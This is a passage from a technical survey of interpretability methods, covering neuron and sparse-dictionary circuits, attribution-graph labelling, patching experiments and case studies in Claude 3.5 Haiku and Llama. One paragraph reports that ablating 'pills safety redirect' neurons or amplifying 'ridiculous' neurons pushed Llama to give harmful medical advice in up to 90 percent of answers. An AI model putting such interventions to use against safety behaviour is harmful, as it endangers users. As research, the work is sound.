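The team found the same hundredfold reduction in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, where neurons again came close to SAE features. Neurons also did well when the researchers scored nodes without contrasting prompts, as is necessary for most ordinary text.

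Two patterns in the scores help explain the small circuits. A few neurons had very large effects, whereas MLP outputs had more even effects, so a circuit needed more of them to reach the same total effect. The important neurons were also spread through the model's layers, while the important MLP outputs were concentrated in the last two.

Edges were harder to prune. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the team had to keep about a tenth of the candidate edges, still tens of thousands of connections, to exceed 80 percent faithfulness. Edges scored by direct effect, as in an attribution graph, gave better circuits than edges scored by total effect.

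A neuron circuit describes only the MLP blocks. The attention heads keep running during the test, so a faithfulness near 1 means these neurons are enough as long as attention works normally. A circuit of 200 neurons is therefore not a complete account of how the model handles agreement. SAE circuits restricted to MLP outputs have the same limitation, so it doesn't bias the comparison between the two.

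A small circuit is easier to read only if its nodes are easy to interpret. Arora and colleagues examined a 500-neuron circuit for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars". They found middle-layer neurons for the noun's number at "secretaries" and "near", and late-layer neurons for the coming verb's number at "cars". One neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages. Others are stranger, such as one in layer 30 that is positive at the end of phrases like "Chen and Sandino" and negative on plural forms in German and Ukrainian. The automatic descriptions often missed what a neuron responds to. For one that responds to plural subjects in English, the description began "direct references to objects or concepts". Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they want better ways to group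 and describe them.

### Why transcoders beat neurons in an earlier test

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues had reached a much less favourable conclusion about neurons. They found that cross-layer and per-layer transcoders both did substantially better than neurons in their 18-layer model.

To make the neurons sparse, they set every activation below a threshold to zero. They compared a range of thresholds on reconstruction error, the number of active units and interpretability as rated by a language model. For the graph scores, they picked the threshold at which neurons were about as interpretable as the features in their smallest dictionaries.

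This result is compatible with the later one by Arora and colleagues. Ameisen and colleagues measured how well a person could understand each unit and how much of a graph's influence would pass through understandable units, while Arora and colleagues measured how few units could preserve the model's preference for one verb form over another. A set of 200 neurons can be enough to determine the verb form even if a typical neuron is harder to describe than a typical transcoder feature.

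The results also depended on how each team chose its neurons. With no threshold, the neurons reproduce each MLP block's output exactly, so the graph has no error nodes and a perfect replacement score, but it has far too many nodes to read. As the threshold rises, the activity of the discarded neurons moves into the error nodes and the score falls. The size of a neuron's activation is also a poor guide to its importance for a given answer. For example, a weakly active neuron may have a lot more influence on whether the next word is "is" or "are" than a strongly active one, which may have none. Arora and colleagues selected neurons by their estimated effect on the output, and they point out that Ameisen and colleagues never tested neurons chosen this way.

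Arora and colleagues, in turn, compared neurons with SAE features on the agreement benchmark but did not include transcoders. The two teams also used different models, and architecture may matter. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLPs, which multiply two signals as in the formula for h, let a model store more features without making its neurons less sparse. A fair test would rank neurons and transcoder features in the same model by the same measure of effect, and then have people label both.

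### Consistency across prompts

So far neurons and SAE features look about equally good for finding small circuits. Li and Subramani found that they also share a weakness, which is that few units are reused across prompts for the same task. Across the five models, neuron circuits were much more specific than component circuits, with a gap of 29.4 points under EAP-IG. But median reuse was only 3.9 percent, meaning that nearly all the neurons in one prompt's circuit were missing from the task's circuit because fewer than half of the prompts used them. The results were similar with RelP, and with mean ablation instead of zero ablation.

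For Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani repeated the tests with features from public SAEs trained on the residual stream after each layer:

| | Components | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the model | 234 | 239,616 | 425,984 |
| Reuse across prompts | 91 to 100% | 9.4% on average | 17.3% on average |
| Specificity gap (share of original accuracy) | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |
| Average size of a task's circuit | about 23 | 2,242 | 226 |

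Most of the features' small lead in consistency came from addition, where reuse rose from 4 percent for neurons to 41 percent.

The last row seems to favour features by a factor of ten, which would conflict with the results on agreement. Part of the difference comes from how Li and Subramani counted the top 10 percent. They took a tenth of all neurons in the model, or about 24,000 per prompt, but only a tenth of the features whose activation differed between the two prompts, or about 1,100 to 3,100. The smaller feature circuits still had nearly the same effects on accuracy, so the advantage may be partly real. Measuring it would require shrinking the neuron circuits until they stopped working. Li and Subramani also kept the SAE errors at their original values during each ablation, so any information in those errors survived. In one layer the errors made up 53 percent of the variance.

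A circuit can be correct even if few of its features are reused across prompts. In the IOI task, ablating the 256 features that most prompts shared left accuracy at 100 percent. But ablating each prompt's own top features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats, which means its probability fell by a factor of at least 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template and that the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

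That is roughly what you would expect if the features represent particular names. The model could process a prompt about Mary and a prompt about Frodo in the same steps, using different features at each step. A head that copies names would appear in both circuits, because it does the same thing for any name. The right unit therefore depends on whether the researcher wants to know what the model does in general or what information it used on one prompt.

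### Feature splitting and absorption

Circuits can also differ between prompts because the dictionary can represent the same thing in different ways. Larger dictionaries tend to split a feature into several more specific ones, such as the three "digital" features in the acronym graph. A person can combine these into a supernode, but an algorithm that keeps only high-scoring nodes might discard all three if each has a third of the total effect.

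Feature absorption is harder to notice. David Chanin and colleagues coined the term after finding SAE features that appear to represent a general property, such as "starts with S", but stay inactive on some words that have it. On such a word, a more specific feature represents the property instead.

The sparsity penalty gives training a reason to do this. Let s be a direction of length one that means "starts with S", and let t be another, at right angles to s, for everything else about the word "short". The activation is s on other words beginning with S, and s + t on "short". Two dictionaries can represent this perfectly:

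- One has a feature for s and a feature for t. On "short" both have an activation of 1, so the penalty is 2λ.
- The other has a feature for s that switches off on "short", and a feature for the combined direction (s + t)/√2. On "short" only the combined feature is active, with an activation of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ.

The second dictionary has the same reconstruction error and a lower penalty, so training will favor it. Its encoder can easily switch off the first feature on "short", for instance by reading s − t, which gives 0 on "short" and 1 on other S-words.

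Suppose a model uses the first letter of each word to form an acronym. For most words beginning with S, the circuit will contain a "starts with S" feature, but for "short" it will contain a "short" feature in the same place. Someone comparing the two graphs might conclude that the model had memorised something about "short", although it used the same direction s both times. Examples of the general feature's activity wouldn't reveal the problem either, because they would only show words that activate it. Transcoders are trained with a similar penalty on active features, which encourages the same problem.

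It is unclear how much harm this does in practice. Li and Subramani repeated their test with SAEs four times as wide, which should split features further. Reuse stayed the same on IOI and on a multiple-choice task about colours, and fell slightly on addition. Arora and colleagues also found that SAE width made little difference to circuit size in Gemma-2-2B. So splitting doesn't seem to explain most of the variation between prompts, at least at these sizes. Neither test measured absorption directly.

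### Are neurons already interpretable?

There would be little reason to accept these problems if neurons were as easy to label as features. Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, now thinks neurons are nearly that easy to label. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay the company Goodfire published in October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition.

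Part of Cammarata's argument concerns InceptionV1, the image classifier with the neuron for cat faces and car fronts. He now believes the neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). He and Chris Olah had also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as superposition would predict. He now says no later neuron reads out that combination of dog neurons. When he retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with some later improvements to its architecture, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

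Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" have one main job, and another 7 percent or so have two related jobs. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that does one thing when positive and another when negative has two poles with one job each. He attributes much of the remaining confusion to neurons that come to respond to more things, step by step, during training. One first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

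The 90 percent figure depends on judgements about how weak an activation can be and still count, and about when two jobs count as the same job. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the number as a rough guide. According to the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

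In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations on every forward pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. They also grouped each neuron's activations by the circuits it took part in, instead of by the topics of the texts that activated it. Most neurons had a single circuit role, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

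AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron by running experiments on it. Using only the description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text is rarely related to a neuron's subject. In a harder test, the language model predicted the neuron's strong activations word by word. Replacing the real values with these predictions undid 73 percent of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

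A separate study by Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, supports looking at what a neuron does as well as what activates it. They describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but its output is the same in both cases. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases. Facts usually depended on many neurons, though these were generally related to the fact.

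Neurons had more mixed results in practical tests. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked neurons without any training and used them to steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The sharpest reply to Goodfire concerns how many neurons are active. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same test to 23 open models, asking how many neurons each had to keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. Within each family of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. But they have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose:

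| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

For comparison, the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has an average of 235 active features per token. It also reproduces the model much less accurately, so the counts don't measure the same thing. Neurons preserve what the model computes but give researchers hundreds of thousands of active parts to sort through, which a dictionary reduces to a few hundred by omitting some of the computation.

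A circuit for one behaviour needs far fewer neurons than these totals. The circuit for subject-verb agreement needs only 200, because most active neurons don't affect the choice between two verb forms. The totals matter more for explaining everything the model does at a given word. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the claim that 90 percent of poles have one main function.

Superposition might also exist in some parts of a model and not in others. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greatest, but not among MLP neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If that is right, neurons are suitable nodes inside the MLP blocks, but reading the residual stream between those blocks still requires a dictionary.

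### Models trained to have small circuits

Researchers can also train a model whose neurons are easier to interpret, instead of searching for better units in an existing one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers in which most of the weights had to be exactly zero, so each neuron connected to only a few others. They then pruned away whatever a simple task didn't need. The neurons in the remaining circuits often matched recognisable concepts and had few connections to trace. This method doesn't use a dictionary, so the circuits have no error nodes.

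Sparser models were less capable at a given size. Gao and colleagues also found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. Their method mainly explains models built for the purpose, and they had only preliminary results on using such models to explain ordinary ones.

Ordinary models may also be becoming slightly sparser for reasons of efficiency. Arora and colleagues note that a mixture-of-experts model enforces a kind of sparsity, since each token uses only some of its MLPs. This routing can make individual neurons look more selective than they are. In two such models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's choice of tokens for each expert with groups made by a standard clustering algorithm, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens beforehand, so a circuit that includes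 only the neurons would leave out the router's sorting.

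## Labelling the graph and testing it by intervention

A pruned attribution graph is a network of numbered features. To turn it into an explanation, a researcher has to work out what each feature responds to and what it promotes, group the features that play the same role, and follow the strongest paths from the prompt to the output. The result is a hypothesis, which the researcher then tests by changing some features in the original model.

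### From numbered features to supernodes

Ameisen and colleagues label a feature mainly by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. They also look at the tokens it directly promotes or suppresses and at the features it connects to. Features in early layers are usually easy to label, since many respond to a single word or a few related ones. Many late features are easy too, because they promote one word. Features in the middle layers are more abstract and harder to label. The team sometimes started from automatic labels but found human ones more reliable.

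Labelling single features is not enough because of feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, as a true "say during" feature would be, but found none. Each feature covered only some of the contexts that lead to the word, so the label "say during" fits only a group of features.

How features are grouped into supernodes depends on the prompt and the claim the researcher wants to make. Features in a supernode should promote one another and push later features in the same direction, but each can have more than one meaning. In a graph about Michael Jordan, the team kept a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name, because only its response to the name mattered for that prompt.

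The edge from supernode S to supernode T is a weighted average:

edge(S→T) = Σₜ eₜ (Σₛ Aₜₛ) / Σₜ eₜ

The sums run over the features t in T and s in S. Aₜₛ is the share of t's input that comes from s, and eₜ is the share that comes from outside T. Suppose T has two features. The first gets 0.6 of its input from S and none from T. The second gets 0.2 from S and 0.5 from the first. The edge weight is then (1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) / 1.5, or about 0.47. The second feature counts for less because it partly repeats the first.

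### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test of labelling because researchers can try every case. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which it completes with "95". They then measured each important feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted it on a grid, with one number on each axis. A feature that responds to the total appears as a diagonal line, and one that responds to the last digits appears as a regular pattern of dots.

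The labelled graph has two main kinds of path:

- On the last-digit path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a "6 + 9" feature, which activates features for "the sum ends in 5".
- On the size paths, features for numbers near 36 and near 59 activate features for a sum of about 92. Some of these are more precise than others.

The paths meet in features for "the sum ends in 95", which promote the answer. Neither path has to compute the exact sum, because 95 is the only number ending in 5 that is close enough to 92.

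Ameisen and colleagues call the "6 + 9" feature a lookup table feature, and they explain why the model needs something like it. If attention brings both numbers to the "=" position, a feature's input there is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers:

p(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + c

It follows that

p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4)

A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The left side would then be high, so the feature would also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. So no feature can detect a sum in one step. A "6 + 9" feature can work in one step because it responds to only one pair of digits. If each digit contributes 1 and c is −1.5, its input is 0.5 when both digits are present and negative otherwise. Later features can combine several of these lookups. For example, a "the sum ends in 5" feature receives input from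 both "6 + 9" and "7 + 8".

### Mistakes in labelling

Even for addition, Ameisen and colleagues made numerous mistakes when they labelled features from example texts alone. They mistook a "6 + 9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature because a number ending in 5 came next in the texts. They had trouble distinguishing features for rough size at different scales. Some features seemed to respond to only a few numbers because those numbers were common in the data. The team found these errors by checking features against the full grid of sums, but no such grid exists for a feature labelled "harmful request", and they expect labels in areas like that to be worse.

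A related problem is that a label based on what activates a feature can be wrong about what the feature does. In an independent replication, Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers trained a CLT for GPT-2 small and studied the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which calls for a later year. The texts that most activated one influential feature contained later years in a chronology, including one in Roman numerals, which suggested the label "later year". The researchers then measured which years the feature promoted after about 100 different starting years. It promoted much the same high numbers each time, including 62 after 1790, although 1762 is earlier. The feature favours large numbers but doesn't compare them with the starting year. Goodfire suggests that the comparison may emerge only when many features act together, though the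 reason for the mismatch is unclear.

### Automating the labels

Reading one graph by hand can take an experienced person about two hours. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole procedure. It uses neuron circuits, but the method also works with other units. For each neuron, ADAG computes how much every earlier token contributed to its activation and how much the neuron contributed to each candidate next token. Example texts usually show only the words around the point where a neuron is active, but after the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens did not explain a neuron's activity well.

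ADAG then groups neurons that have similar inputs and similar outputs. If a is the similarity of two neurons' inputs and c that of their outputs, with negative values set to zero, the combined similarity is

2ac / (a + c)

Two neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions have c = 0, so their similarity is 0 however alike their inputs are. With an ordinary average, they would often end up in the same group, where their effects would partly cancel.

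Finally, one language model writes a description of each group, and another predicts the group's scores from the description alone. The correlation between predicted and real scores measures the description's quality. On eight hand-made supernodes from the Dallas circuit, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs, compared with 0.78 and 0.65 for a human expert's. The comparison is biased towards the automatic descriptions because they were selected as the best of 20 attempts using the same score.

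Ablating some groups also changed the output in ways that fit their labels. Llama gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5 percent on the Dallas prompt. When Arora and colleagues set a group labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero, that probability fell to 52.7 percent and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1 percent. Ablating a group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4 percent. Most other groups had little effect when ablated alone.

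They also applied ADAG to a prompt that sometimes leads Llama to give dangerous medical advice. In the prompt, an impatient user calls the assistant's advice "ridiculous" and asks about five leftover pills. Ablating 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the share of harmful answers from 28 to 88 percent, but it also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5 to 21 percent. Doubling the activity of 23 neurons that respond to "ridiculous" raised the share of harmful answers to 90 percent. Ablating a group labelled "urgent medication reminders" eliminated harmful answers, but Arora and colleagues think these neurons mainly help the model follow instructions in general, so the label may not describe their main role.

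Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, use fixed rules instead of a learned grouping. A language model writes four or five short prompts about the concepts in the original prompt, and the rules classify each feature by where it is most active across them. One feature in Gemma-2-2B is most active on "is" in the Dallas prompt. On the other prompts it is active on "is", "the" or "as", always just before "capital", so the rules label it "say capital" rather than a detector for "is".

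Birardi and Paulo test their supernodes by suppressing the features for one state, its city and its capital, amplifying those for another, and checking whether the model names the second state's capital. With Austin as the target, the swap worked for 40 of the 49 other states. It worked for 38 when the Texas features came from a human's supernodes, though the features to suppress still came from the automatic method because nobody had labelled the other 49 graphs by hand. Swapping random features never worked, and swapping the features with the most influence on the output worked for at most 6 states.

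Results in other areas varied:

| Task | Swaps tried | Success with labelled features | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of a product's maker | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The random sets had the same number of features in each layer as the labelled ones. For both kinds of set, the researchers tried several combinations and strengths and counted a swap as successful if any attempt worked. The table therefore shows that the labels identify useful features, but not that the researchers could have predicted the right combination or strength from the graph.

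In three of the four tasks, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did, but they didn't lead the model to the intended new answer. An experiment that only removes the right answer is therefore weak evidence for a circuit, since damage almost anywhere might have the same effect.

### Constrained patching

A cross-layer feature is awkward to change because it writes to many layers. Suppose it writes to layers 2 and 3. In the original model, layer 3's output may depend partly on layer 2's. Changing what the feature writes to layer 2 would then also change layer 3's output, so changing what it writes to layer 3 as well would count the same effect twice.

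Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention weights.
2. Choose a range of layers and multiply the feature's activation by a factor M.
3. Work out the new MLP outputs in that range from the recorded ones, and hold them at these values.
4. Let the later MLP blocks respond as usual, with the attention weights still fixed, and measure the later features and the output.

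If the feature has activation a and writes along the vector dₗ in layer l, the new MLP output is

yₗ′ = yₗ + (M − 1) a dₗ

Setting M = 0 removes the feature's contribution. Setting M = −1 subtracts the contribution twice, which reverses its sign.

Ameisen and colleagues usually have to go at least this far to change the answer. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of a mechanism even when the graph describes it correctly. The patch covers only some of the layers a feature writes to, and similar features outside the supernode may carry the same information. In the acronym graph, setting the single "say _A" feature to −1 times its value had little effect on the output, and they had to use a factor of −5 instead.

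This makes the results harder to interpret. A feature is never negative in normal use, so the intervention creates a state the model doesn't otherwise reach, with the same risk as the noisy activations in early patching studies. The team also chose the range of layers where the intervention suppressed the answer most. A large effect under these conditions shows that the feature can influence the answer, but it is weak evidence of how much the feature contributed on the original prompt.

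Some of the agreement between the experiment and the graph is also guaranteed. If the graph contains a direct edge from A to B, suppressing A almost has to lower B, because the experiment uses the same vectors and attention weights as the graph. If B then activates C, which promotes the answer, it is more informative to check whether C and the answer also change as predicted.

### What happened when the "6" was suppressed

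For 36 + 59, the graph predicts that suppressing the "ends in 6" features will disrupt the last digit of the sum but not its rough size. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed them, "6 + 9", "the sum ends in 5" and "the sum ends in 95" all weakened, while "about 92" stayed mostly intact. When they instead suppressed the features for the rough size of the two numbers, the size path weakened and the last-digit path did not. Each intervention weakened one path and left the other largely unchanged, which is good evidence that the two paths are separate.

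The answers themselves are harder to explain. With "6" suppressed, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. With "9" suppressed, it answered 91. One possible explanation fits only the first result. The size path may have supplied the leading 9, while the last-digit path, left with only a 9, added it to itself to get 18. By the same reasoning, suppressing "9" should leave 6 + 6 = 12 and give 92, not 91.

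The graph predicted which part of the answer would change but not what it would change to. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the new digits. Pushing a feature to its negative doesn't specify another digit to replace it, so there is no obvious right answer to predict. Replacing "ends in 6" with "ends in 7" would be a sharper test, because the last digit should then become 6.

### How well graphs predict interventions

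Case studies like this one can't show how often a graph is right, so Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the change in each later feature. The influence that the graph assigned to one feature over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. Few pairs of features had a large influence and no effect, or the reverse. A feature's influence on the output also predicted the effect of ablating it better than the feature's activation or its direct edge to the output did.

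The correlation probably makes the graphs look somewhat better than they are, because it includes direct effects, which the experiment almost guarantees. Influence also has no sign, so the test doesn't show whether the graph correctly identified which features promote others and which suppress them.

A more demanding test measures the mechanistic faithfulness of the local replacement model as a whole. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change in the replacement model and in the original, then compared the resulting changes in later layers. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Squaring this gives 0.64, so about 36 percent of the squared size of the change in one model was perpendicular to the change in the other.

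The differences grew with each further layer. The direction of the change drifted gradually, while its size could become very wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. The team suspects that the frozen normalisation causes the errors in size, because it no longer scales the residual stream back when a change makes it larger. Per-layer transcoders had similar problems, though their errors were smaller after one layer and grew slightly faster.

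These figures are compatible with the many successful case studies because the case studies use a much less demanding test. They change whole supernodes, choose the most effective layers, and check only whether other groups become stronger or weaker. A graph can pass this test and still be a poor guide to the effect of a single feature many layers later.

### Can a CLT skip steps?

A CLT could also reproduce every activation and still leave out steps the model takes, as the Copenhagen graph suggested. A network small enough to write out in full shows that this can happen.

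The network has two layers and four inputs, each +1 or −1. It has to decide whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a differs from b, either e or f is 1. If c differs from d, either g or h is 1. The second layer computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

which is 1 only if both pairs differ. The network therefore needs two steps, and the second depends on the first.

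When researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, it reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Four first-layer features worked like a lookup table, each responding to one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes and writing the final result directly to the second layer. A graph built from this CLT would show a single step from the inputs to the answer. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network kept both steps.

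The training penalty encourages this shortcut because it grows with the length of the vector formed by joining all of a CLT feature's decoder vectors. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length √4 = 2. Four separate features, one for each layer, would have a total length of 4. Once an early feature is active, writing to later layers as well adds relatively little to the penalty, even if the original model computes something new there.

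An intervention can expose the error. If we set e, f, g and h to zero in the original network, the second layer never produces a 1, but according to the CLT's graph, this should make no difference. Inputs outside the training set can also reveal the error. With a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 0, the original network gives e = 2 and i = 1. A shortcut feature such as ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), which correctly detects one of the four "yes" inputs, gives 0.

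The evidence from real language models is preliminary. In GPT-2 small, a CLT often used more than three times as many features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders used similar numbers in each layer. In Gemma-2-2B, features in the first two layers made nearly all of the contribution to the output in CLT graphs. With per-layer transcoders, the contribution built up steadily through the model.

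The two dictionaries can even lead to different explanations. Gemma-2-2B can recite the MIT software licence, and it completes "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The graph from per-layer transcoders contains features for lists of present-tense verbs, which combine with features for forms of "sell". The CLT's graph connects the words of the licence almost directly to the answer, as if the model had simply memorised it. The verb features were also active on an invented licence, and suppressing them there changed the form of the predicted verbs. This supports the per-layer graph's explanation, but nobody knows the model's true algorithm, and that graph could contain steps the model doesn't take.

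A shortcut in the graph that still predicts the model's behaviour may be good enough for someone who only wants to know which words mattered. It is less useful for finding out whether the model worked out an answer or recalled it, because the shortcut leaves out the step that would distinguish the two.

### More than one explanation can fit

Even without such a bias, the tests may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network is small enough to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, or about 45,500 in total. Most of these interpretations contradict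 one another.

The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Choosing the simplest circuit still didn't narrow these to a single explanation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, which gives some hope for language models because they have to use the same parts for many tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are very different from language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why.

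Some of these differences may not matter. The 75 copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied differed in their edges but seemed to do the same thing. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six models, ablations had already shown that the two rules used different components, and the tests correctly showed that the circuits differed in function. Two different graphs therefore do not prove that there are two mechanisms, but a researcher can test whether there are. These experiments used whole components, so they do not show whether the same holds for features.

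An attribution graph is less ambiguous in one respect, because a given dictionary and prompt determine all the edges. But the researcher still has to choose a dictionary and group the features, and different choices can give different explanations, as with the MIT licence.

### Random networks

Some methods give plausible results even when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. In a standard statistical analysis, parts of its brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for chance.

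The paper describes a similar result for BERT, an older language model, when its weights were random. Some of its activations were correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on them did better than chance. A standard correction would remove the correlations. The classifier's result is harder to correct for, because even random weights preserve information about the words in a review. Other studies have found interpretable-looking SAE features in randomly initialised transformers. Sensible labels are therefore not evidence that the model learned anything.

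*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a suitable random version of the model, such as one with random weights, a single reset block, or randomly rotated activations. The result on the original model should be clearly better. If it beats all B random versions, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 versions are enough to get below 0.05. Several of these controls need only one forward pass each.

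Random weights are a better control for labels than for a complete circuit. A network with random weights can't add 36 and 59, so it produces no correct answer to trace. For interventions, a more useful control is a random set of features in the trained model, as in Birardi and Paulo's swaps. Researchers who use a graph only to come up with ideas don't need these controls until they claim that the model works as the graph suggests.

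### What to check in a published circuit

A reader can ask for the following evidence:

- The labels predict a feature's activity on new texts, including similar texts that should not activate it.
- The researchers wrote down their predictions before the intervention, along with the layers and strength they would use.
- The predictions concern effects at least two steps away, since direct effects are almost guaranteed.
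- The intervention produces a particular new answer and doesn't just destroy the old one.
- Random features, matched for number and layer, don't have the same effect, and neither do the most influential features chosen without labels.
- The explanation works on held-out prompts that played no part in finding or labelling the circuit.
- A graph from another kind of dictionary, such as per-layer transcoders, contains the same intermediate steps.

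## Behaviours that feature circuits have explained

Most of the best-known feature circuits come from Lindsey and colleagues, who published ten case studies in 2025, nearly all on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They estimate that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a rough impression from the method's developers, with no count of prompts or fixed standard for success. The published cases all come from that quarter, and they say that even in these cases their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

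Lindsey and colleagues call the cases existence proofs. Each one is evidence that a mechanism operates on a particular prompt, but not that it is common. The selection probably favours behaviours with a few clear steps, because those are the easiest to follow in a graph, so we can't infer from the cases whether language models usually work in such steps. However, the team labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of any intervention, so they are less likely to have fitted the labels to the results.

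### Recalling a fact in two steps

The graph for the Dallas prompt, which Haiku completes with "Austin", has two branches that both lead to "say Austin" features. One contains the step from Dallas to Texas. In the other, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capital cities.

Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each group of features in turn. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged.

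The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found "California" features where the first graph had "Texas" features. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Swaps that replaced Texas with a place that isn't a US state needed stronger activations.

The experiments don't settle how much the ordinary answer depends on the Texas step. The California features evidently outweighed the direct path from Dallas to Austin, but the researchers had chosen how strongly to activate them. The graph also contains a late feature that lowers the logit of "Austin" just before the model produces the word. Lindsey and colleagues often see such features and suspect that they regulate the model's confidence.

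The team got a similar result when they described to Haiku a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and raised liver enzymes, and asked which other symptom to check for. Haiku suggested visual disturbances. The word "preeclampsia" (a dangerous complication of pregnancy) didn't appear in the prompt, but the graph contained features for it, which received most of their input from the pregnancy and blood-pressure features. When the team suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's top suggestion became decreased appetite, a symptom of the gallbladder and bile-duct disorders that also had active features in the graph. This case had one obvious diagnosis. In a harder example about heart failure, the team couldn't tell from the graph whether the model was comparing the two possible diagnoses.

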